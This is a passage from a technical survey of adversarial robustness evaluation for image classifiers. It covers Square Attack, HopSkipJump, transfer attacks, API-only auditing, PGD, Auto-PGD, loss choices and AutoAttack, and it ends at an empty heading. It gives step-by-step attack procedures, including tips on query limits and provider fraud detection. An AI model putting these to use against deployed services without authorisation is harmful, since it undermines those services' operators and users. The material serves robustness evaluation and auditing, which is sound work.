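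In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) compared how much computation attacks needed against an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network. DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. Their label-only attack needed 1.2 million forward passes to find changes of similar size.

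White-box access also lets the evaluator read how a defence works and design an adaptive attack against it.

### Output scores: Square Attack

If the model returns a score for every class, the evaluator can compute the margin and see whether a change has reduced it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built a simple random search on this. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

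1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. Shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign. Set every value in the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε accordingly, and clip the result to the valid range.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
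5. Repeat from step 2 with gradually smaller squares, until the model errs or the queries run out.

On a 224-by-224 image with a budget of 10,000 queries, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

The linear classifier from the first section shows how scores help an attack. Its margin is 2x₁ − x₂, which is 0.25 at the point (0.3, 0.35). Suppose the search starts at (0.4, 0.25), the worst corner for the attacker, where the margin is 0.55. Moving the first coordinate to 0.2 cuts the margin to 0.15, so the attack keeps the change. Moving the second to 0.45 then brings the margin to −0.05, and the attack succeeds. An evaluator who saw only labels would have seen "A" before and after the first move, and couldn't have told that the move helped.

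Squares work well because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, about three times the usual limit. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed randomly scattered values, and 73 when it changed the same number of values in squares with one sign per colour channel.

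Across three undefended ImageNet networks, the attack needed an average of 31 to 197 queries when it succeeded, and it failed on at most 0.3% of images. On one network the median was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. Each failed attack uses the entire query budget, so testing a robust model takes far more queries.

### Predicted label only: walking along the boundary

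A label usually changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the main difficulty for label-only attacks, which have to search close to the boundary because labels elsewhere provide almost no information.

Boundary Attack, the method of Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. At each step it makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image the same, then a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it. It adjusts the size of the random move so that about half of these moves leave the image misclassified. The image gradually comes to look like the original but is still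 misclassified.

This wastes queries, because the attack throws away every move that fails. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too. Each round has three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Mix the misclassified image with the original, and use a binary search to find the mixture at which the label changes.
2. **Estimate a direction.** Add many tiny random perturbations u₁, …, u_B to that boundary point and query each one. Give it φ = +1 if the model errs and −1 if it doesn't. The average of φ·u points roughly away from the correct class.
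3. **Jump.** Move in that direction, halving the step until the model errs at the new point. The next round starts from there.

The attack uses 100 perturbations in the first round, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it found adversarial examples within 8/255 for about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. The attack library Foolbox (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Foolbox Native*, 2020) includes reference versions of both attacks.

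The number of queries an attack is allowed can determine whether an image counts as robust. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The standard limit is 4/255, or about 0.0157. An evaluator who stopped at 5,000 queries would have counted at least half of these images as robust, although the median after 20,000 queries was less than half the limit.

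Recent attacks need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only over the signs of the changes. It chooses the initial signs from the image's frequency content, then flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. At ε = 0.05, the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. Against four commercial image-labelling services, one version succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with an average of about 20 queries.

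Models trained on adversarial examples are much harder to fool. Within 1,000 queries, the same attack fooled one such CIFAR-10 model on only 21% to 22.5% of images. Label-only attacks quickly expose an undefended model, but a test with few queries gives little evidence of how robust a defended model is.

### No queries: transfer

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. In a transfer attack, the evaluator trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target. The attack requires suitable training data or a ready-made substitute, but no access to the target until the final test.

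The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model. Dong and colleagues used a robust substitute for most of their CIFAR-10 tests because examples made on weaker models rarely fooled the two most robust targets. Brendel and colleagues mention earlier work in which examples made on several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time. A failed transfer attack may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose a poor substitute.

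### How limited access raises the score

Dong and colleagues tested the same models against attacks with different levels of access. The table gives accuracies at a perturbation size of 8/255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and for one trained on PGD examples. The score-based attacks could make up to 20,000 queries per image.

| Access and attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on PGD examples |
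|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Transfer, basic iterative method | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| Scores, NES | 0.0% | 65.5% |
| Scores, NATTACK | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| White-box, basic iterative method | 0.0% | 48.3% |

Under transfer attacks, the two networks look equally robust, although one of them has no robustness at this perturbation limit. Results also vary between attacks that need the same access. NES estimates a gradient from random probes, while NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to succeed. On the second network their results differ by 17 points, and NATTACK almost matches the white-box attack.

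Croce and Hein report the accuracy of many models under Square Attack alone and under AutoAttack, which combines it with three gradient-based attacks. The CIFAR-10 model of Carmon and colleagues (2019) has a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Its accuracy falls to 66.63% under Square Attack alone, with 5,000 queries per image, and to 59.53% under AutoAttack. On the 10,000 test images, Square Attack missed 710 failures that the other attacks found, about a quarter of all the failures AutoAttack found. On an ImageNet model, Square Attack missed more than half of the failures, with accuracy at 46.8% under Square Attack alone and 27.6% under AutoAttack.

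The gap between accuracy under Square Attack and accuracy under AutoAttack varies too much between models for a fixed correction to work. A CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang (2019) scores 66.77% under Square Attack, slightly above the model of Carmon and colleagues, but only 26.93% under AutoAttack. An evaluator with access only to the models' output scores could have ranked the weaker model first.

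Attacks that need less access are sometimes stronger. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On one CIFAR-10 defence, it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 32.34%. Gradients can be misleading, and Square Attack avoids this problem by using random search instead. An evaluator with the model's weights can also run Square Attack, so extra access never raises the accuracy that remains after all the attacks are combined.

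### What an auditor with only an API can conclude

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only API access, which lets them submit inputs and receive outputs, while a company's own teams may have full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to model internals at the leading AI companies is "currently highly limited" and depends on what the developer chooses to allow.

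An auditor with only API access can still prove that a system fails, since confirming an adversarial example takes one query. Apart from sampling error, the robust accuracy the auditor measures is an upper bound on the true value. A score of 5% is therefore strong evidence of fragility, but if the score is 65%, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 65%.

API tests also have an advantage over tests of the bare model, because they include whatever filters and preprocessing the service applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least API access because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But, as Casper and colleagues point out, an auditor with only API access can't test the components separately. If an attack fails, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier resisted it or a filter removed the perturbation.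 If the filter removed it, the same classifier may still be vulnerable when someone runs it elsewhere without the filter.

Testing a model only through its API is reasonable if the weights are secret, so that real attackers also have only the API, and if the robustness claim is limited to attackers with a stated query budget. The claim fails if the weights leak. It can also go out of date without any change to the model, because newer attacks may need fewer queries. HopSkipJump cut the number of queries needed for a label-only attack roughly twentyfold in the CIFAR-10 comparison above, and Liu and colleagues have since cut it further.

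*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness audit as an assessment of whether the available evidence supports a specific claim. For an API test, that claim should name the type of output, the attacks and the number of queries per image. For example, the evidence can support the claim that no more than 65% of images withstand an attacker with 5,000 score queries, but not the claim that the model is 65% robust.

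Developers can allow stronger tests without giving away the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model, including gradient attacks, but cannot copy its parameters. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) requires more access. The auditor also gets the training data and procedure, adds or changes training samples, and looks for the weakest cases in the resulting model. It argues that an average such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

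### Practical obstacles

**Query limits.** Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 5,000 queries on each of 1,000 images would take up to 46 hours, and Boundary Attack, at 1.2 million queries per image, would take 463 days. To save time, an auditor can test fewer images, which widens the margin of error, or use fewer queries on each, which raises the score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that rate limits may also leave evaluators of dangerous capabilities with too few results for statistical significance.

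A service may also treat a stream of nearly identical images as fraud and block it. If this ends an attack on an image, that image is untested, and the auditor shouldn't count it as robust. It is best to agree on an exemption with the provider before testing.

Attacks that rely on scores can fail when a service rounds them or leaves some out. If a two-class service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, it returns 1.00 for every logit margin above about 5.3, so a change that cuts the margin from 12 to 6 has no visible effect. Square Attack keeps a change only if the loss falls, so it would discard this one and make no progress. Some services return scores only for the classes they detect, as Clarifai's did when Brendel and colleagues tested it. Without the runner-up's score, an evaluator can't compute the margin. A label-only attack avoids both problems but needs more queries.

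If a model's answers vary from run to run, an attack may by chance keep a useless change to the input or drop a useful one. Croce and Hein modified Square Attack to average 20 runs before each decision, which raised the total to 20,000 queries per image. One randomised CIFAR-10 defence still had 78.61% accuracy under this attack, but 45.56% under the full set of attacks. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap for RSE, the noise-averaging model from the previous section, which had 79.7% accuracy under NES but only 23.5% under the white-box attack.

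Many services resize or compress an image before they classify it, and this hidden preprocessing can erase part of the perturbation. In the ImageNet tests of Dong and colleagues, models that compressed or coarsened their inputs were sometimes much more accurate under score-based and label-only attacks. An auditor who knows the model's input size can upload images at that size to avoid resizing.

Rounding to whole brightness steps can make HopSkipJump fail completely. With the published settings, when the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 original, each random probe has a total length of 0.5/3,072, or about 0.00016, while one brightness step is 0.0039. If the auditor saves the probes as ordinary image files, nearly all of them become the same image, and the direction estimated from them is meaningless. To avoid this, the probes have to be large enough to change the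 image after rounding.

### Why verification needs the weights

A verifier uses the model's weights and architecture to calculate what each layer can output over the whole perturbation set. Queries can't replace this calculation, because however many points an auditor tests, another network could give the same answers at all of them and still misclassify a point in between.

Randomised smoothing is a partial exception. It needs only the model's predicted labels, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input.

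A proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed. If the deployed service uses different weights or resizes its inputs first, the proof doesn't apply to it. An auditor can look for such differences by sending the same images to the analysed network and the service and comparing the outputs, so API access is useful even when the developer has supplied the weights.

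## How gradient attacks search for a failure

White-box attacks follow the gradient of a loss to increase it. The gradient describes the loss only near the current point, so the attack also needs a rule for how far to move before recomputing the gradient. Gradient attacks differ mainly in this step size and in the loss they use. Both choices affect the measured adversarial accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 model, described below, replacing the loss lowers it from about 79% to 40%.

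### One step: FGSM

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the logistic regression model in the first section. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. It is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation only for linear models, but it is often enough to break an undefended network. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a multi-layer MNIST network to 89.4%.

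*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is a fast attack, not an optimal one, so a high score under FGSM can overstate a classifier's robustness. When Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM examples to the training data, the error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to them and have no robustness against PGD.

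A network with two pixels and one ReLU shows how a single step can fail. Let its margin be

margin(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 0.43).

The original input is (0.50, 0.40), with a margin of 0.10, and ε is 0.1. The ReLU is off at this input, and raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by 0.1, to (0.60, 0.50). But the ReLU turns on when the second pixel passes 0.43, and raising that pixel further increases the margin. The margin at (0.60, 0.50) is 0.11, slightly higher than at the start, so the attack fails even though (0.60, 0.43) is an adversarial example with a margin of −0.03.

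### Many small steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back into the perturbation set if the step has left it. For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack usually steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

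The loss rises when the margin falls, so both signs are +1. With α = 0.02, the first step moves the two-pixel input from (0.50, 0.40) to (0.52, 0.42). Both pixels are within 0.1 of their original values, so the projection changes nothing. The margin falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The table shows the later steps.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.52, 0.42) | (0.52, 0.42) | 0.06 |
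| 2 | (0.54, 0.44) | (0.54, 0.44) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.42) | 0.02 |
| 4 | (0.58, 0.44) | (0.58, 0.44) | 0.01 |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.42) | (0.60, 0.42) | −0.02 |
| 6 | (0.62, 0.44) | (0.60, 0.44) | −0.01 |

After step 2, the second pixel is above 0.43, so the new gradient moves it back down. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make this correction. Step 5 produces an adversarial example. In step 6, the first pixel would reach 0.62, but the projection returns it to 0.60.

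Step 6 also leaves the attacker worse off than step 5, so a PGD program should keep the best point it has found. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under a common query budget. They note that existing implementations typically return the last point, which isn't necessarily the best. They also found five programming errors and large differences between implementations of the same attack.

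### Random starts and restarts

PGD can start at the original input, but evaluators usually add a random perturbation of up to ε per pixel first. They can then repeat the attack from several random starting points and count the image as an error if any run succeeds. Restarts help because a network's loss has many separate peaks, and each run climbs only one.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01.

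| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps of 2/255, and 45.8% after 20. The network made about 23% more errors under the 20-step attack than under FGSM.

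The same researchers found that peaks around one image lay about as far apart as random points in the ℓ∞ box, and in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. Because the peaks had similar heights, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. Peaks of similar height can still give different accuracy scores, because a slightly higher peak is enough to change the classifier's decision when an image's margin is close to zero. In the MNIST table, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by almost 3 points.

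### Three weaknesses of PGD

Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in PGD as researchers usually run it. The step size is fixed, the attack doesn't adapt to the total number of iterations, and it proceeds the same way whether or not the loss is rising.

In the two-pixel example, a fixed step of 0.02 makes the second pixel alternate between 0.42 and 0.44 for as long as the attack runs, so it never reaches 0.43, where the margin is lowest. If every margin were 0.025 higher, PGD would never find one below 0.005 and would miss the failure at (0.60, 0.43), where the margin would be −0.005. The loss has only one peak in this example, so PGD can't be climbing the wrong one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes the problem to the sign function, which in effect sets the step size in a way that can prevent convergence even on convex problems,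 the easiest kind.

An attack can also fail because its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested a phishing detector with its Robustness Index, the average accuracy over a range of ε. The index was 0.610 under FGSM but 0.725 under PGD, so PGD looked weaker even though it uses more computation. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1, while ε went up to 0.30. At the larger limits, PGD therefore could not get near the edge of the perturbation set. The researchers varied the step size and confirmed that it had caused the anomaly.

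No single step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 iterations and five restarts on CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The table shows three of these models: one that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, one that Shafahi and colleagues (2019) trained with a variant of the same method that needs less computation, and one that Zhang and Wang (2019) trained with feature scattering.

| Training method | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
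|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Cheaper variant | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |

The smallest step gives the strongest attack on the second model, while the largest gives the strongest on the third, by about 10 points. An evaluator who always used ε/10 would greatly overestimate the robustness of the feature-scattering model.

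The number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps gave no better final result. A run of 1,000 iterations may therefore make nearly all its progress at the start. PGD would need to shorten its step at that point, but it has no rule for doing so.

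### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to fix all three weaknesses. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, N. The attack starts with a large step to explore the perturbation set, then shortens the step when progress slows. It works as follows:

1. Start at a point in the perturbation set, with a step size η of 2ε. Make the first move an ordinary PGD step.
2. At each later iteration k, compute an ordinary PGD step, z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ).
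3. Combine it with the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. If the attack halves it, continue from the best point on record instead of the current one.

A step of 2ε is as wide as the ℓ∞ box, so at first z lies at a corner of the box wherever the current point is. Step 3 adds momentum, which damps these large early jumps by keeping a quarter of the previous move.

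The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss on record has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. Suppose the loss repeatedly rises slightly three times, then falls back to where it began. Exactly 75% of the updates raise the loss, so the first condition never applies, even though the attack makes no overall progress.

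The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. The next interval is 19% of the total, and each later one is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its first step size at iteration 22 only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 updates. If it halves the step at every checkpoint up to iteration 93, the step shrinks to ε/64.

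Halving the step size would solve the two-pixel problem. From the best point, (0.60, 0.42), a plain step of 0.01 instead of 0.02 moves the second pixel to 0.43, where the margin is lowest.

Auto-PGD's checkpoints are set as percentages of the total number of iterations, N, so a longer run explores for longer before the step size can be halved. With N = 1,000, the first possible halving comes at iteration 220. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the loss rose more slowly with larger iteration budgets but ended higher. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD did with any of the seven fixed step sizes tested, and it almost always left the models with lower accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still presents Auto-PGD as the remedy for PGD's problems.

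For some models, Auto-PGD is only slightly stronger than PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest of six PGD variants reduced accuracy to 44.81%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 44.56%. On their MNIST network, the figures were 90.29% and 89.40%. Their conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD was therefore nearly right for their own models.

Auto-PGD can also be weaker than PGD with a well-chosen fixed step. On the feature-scattering model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 62.03%, while PGD with a step of 2ε reduced it to 57.31%. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, so very large steps work better because they resemble a gradient-guided random search. Both accuracy figures are still far too high, since AutoAttack, the ensemble that includes Auto-PGD, reduced the same model's accuracy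 to 36.64%.

### Three losses

An attack succeeds when the margin turns negative, but PGD increases whichever loss the evaluator chooses. Three losses are common. In their formulas, z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest logits in descending order.

**Cross-entropy (CE)** is the loss that most classifiers minimise during training. It is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class:

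CE = −z_y + log(the sum of e^z over all classes)

**The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss** is the margin with its sign reversed:

CW = (the highest logit among the other classes) − z_y

**The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR)**, which Croce and Hein introduced, divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

CW and DLR are positive only if the model is wrong, so their sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. CE has no such threshold. For a correctly classified input, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it approaches 0 as the highest incorrect logit approaches the correct one. DLR uses the third-largest logit, so it needs at least three classes.

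Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, because their order stays the same. The losses respond differently:

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.143 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −2/4 = −0.5 | −200/400 = −0.5 |

The CE gradient vanishes along with the loss. It is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

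∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ over the other classes

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the weights are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. With the larger logits, the weights of the correct class and the runner-up are about 10⁻⁸⁷ in size. The usual single-precision format can't store numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds these weights to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But the sign of zero is zero, so each step leaves the input unchanged.

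The gradient becomes inaccurate well before it disappears. In single precision, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The correct class's term in the gradient then becomes zero, so the attack still steps toward raising the other logits but no longer toward lowering the correct one.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids the exponentials in cross-entropy (CE), so multiplying the logits by 100 makes the CW gradient 100 times larger without changing the signs of its components. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still disrupt CW in principle. Rescaling doesn't affect the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

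### A model whose gradient vanishes

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 iterations of PGD with the CE loss on 1,000 test images, at ε = 0.031, and divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. With smaller logits, fewer entries were zero and the measured accuracy fell sharply, even though dividing the logits does not change the model's decisions.

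On the full test set, the model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs, 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy (CE) loss, and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Changing the step size would not have closed this gap. With five restarts and the CE loss, accuracy was exactly 78.94% under all six PGD variants and Auto-PGD, probably because the random starting points caused the few errors and the steps added none. With the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, PGD reduced accuracy to between 40% and 43%, depending on the step size. Changing the loss was therefore enough to expose nearly all the failures that AutoAttack found.

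Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result, but testing the model with standard PGD and the CE loss would have overstated its robustness by about 39 points.

Logits can also be too close together. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 19 models and found four for which PGD with the CE loss overstated accuracy by more than 7%. Some of the four had very large logits, and others gave all classes such similar outputs that the loss hardly changed between iterations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied a defence's logits by 10 while crafting the attack, which strengthened the gradient and got around the defence. The attack on Atzmon's model needed smaller logits and this one needed larger ones, so an evaluator who uses CE should try scaling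 them in both directions. Vanishing gradients of this kind are one form of gradient masking, and rescaling does not fix the other forms.

### Step size or loss: which matters more?

Croce and Hein compared choices of loss and step size on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. For each loss, they ran PGD at three step sizes, with and without momentum, and Auto-PGD with the same budget. The table gives the average accuracy over these models. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which was most often the strongest of the six PGD variants.

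| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from CE to either of the other losses lowers it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. An evaluator with time for only one improvement should change the loss first. Auto-PGD's advantage is smaller but consistent. It beat the best of the six PGD variants on 32 models with CE, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR, and an evaluator would have to run all six variants to find the best one.

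DLR's lead over CW comes from a few unusual defences. On the Wang and Zhang model from the previous section, the strongest attack with CW left accuracy at 56.71%, while the strongest with DLR cut it to 35.15%. On many ordinary adversarially trained models, CW gives a slightly lower accuracy than DLR.

A later comparison without those defences ranks the losses differently. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 iterations of PGD with each loss on 30 models, shrinking the step size on a fixed schedule from 2ε to zero. CW gave the lowest accuracy on 18 models, CE on the other 12 and DLR on none. But CE's failures were more severe. On the model of Atzmon and colleagues, CE left accuracy at 79.12%, compared with 40.07% for CW and 45.10% for DLR. An evaluator who can't predict which loss will work best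 on a model should run more than one.

Yu and colleagues also propose a loss that keeps CE but rescales the logits before each step. It divides them by the gap between the top two, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors in the gradient small. In the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, an attack with this loss came within 0.4 points of the AutoAttack ensemble on 14 of 15 models, using 100 iterations where AutoAttack used at least 4,900. On the remaining model, accuracy was 47.05% under this attack, about 7 points higher than the 39.76% under AutoAttack.

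### Smooth loss curves do not indicate robustness

Evaluators often plot the loss at each iteration to check that an attack is working. If the curve rises smoothly and levels off, the attack has probably stopped finding improvements. Slow, steady growth in the loss does not by itself show that the model is robust.

Durgule tested this idea in 2026 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The study trained one small convolutional network in three ways: on clean images only, on a mix of clean images and PGD examples with ε = 0.1, and on the same kind of mix with ε = 0.2. It measured adversarial accuracy with 20 steps of PGD and three random starts.

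| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded every step of a single PGD run on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. For the two PGD-trained models, the average loss rose along similar smooth curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, although the models' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points.

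The direction of the gradient was no better a guide. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model, trained at ε = 0.2.

The comparison of loss curves is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded them at ε = 0.1, where the two models have nearly the same accuracy and similar curves are unsurprising. The 60-point difference appears only at ε = 0.2. The result does show that a loss curve at one value of ε can't predict accuracy at a larger one.

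Durgule concludes that the number of steps before an image fails separates the models more clearly. The accuracies at ε = 0.1 imply that one model still classified about 85% of its initially correct images correctly after the attack and the other about 89%, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. The study covers only one small network and one dataset.

More generally, accuracy can't be inferred from average loss because two models with the same average loss can have different accuracies. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.68 on every attacked image. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.39 and its adversarial accuracy is 100%. A second model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the attacked images and 0.15 on the rest, which it misclassifies. Its average loss is also 0.39, but its adversarial accuracy is 80%.

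A flat loss curve is just as ambiguous. It can mean that PGD reached a peak, or that the gradient is zero and the attack never moved, as on most images for the model of Atzmon and colleagues. To tell which happened, the evaluator has to check the gradient or repeat the attack with another loss.

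## Running AutoAttack and Foolbox

No single loss or step size works best on every model, so a careful evaluator runs several attacks. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings on every model, and the evaluator supplies only the model, the test inputs and ε. Foolbox is a library of separate attacks that the evaluator has to assemble into a test.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

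Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their program, list the attacks in the standard version:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run without a target class.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, in one run for each of nine target classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also in one run for each of nine target classes.
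4. Square Attack, in one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. The nine targets are the incorrect classes with the highest logits on the original image. These include every incorrect class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet.

The targeted DLR loss replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of the target class, z_t, and changes the denominator:

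targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With the original denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient whenever the target was the third-highest class of a correctly classified image, because the numerator and denominator would be equal. Replacing z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents this. The formula requires at least four classes, and using nine target classes requires at least ten, so a task with fewer classes needs different settings.

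Croce and Hein chose targeted runs after comparing them with untargeted runs restarted five times. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for Auto-PGD with DLR and in 29 of 32 for FAB. The feature-scattering model's accuracy was 48.96% under untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and 37.29% under the targeted version. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since nine targets take 900 iterations and five restarts take 500. On MNIST, the untargeted runs were usually more effective than the targeted ones, but Square Attack was more effective than both.

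### How FAB finds the nearest boundary

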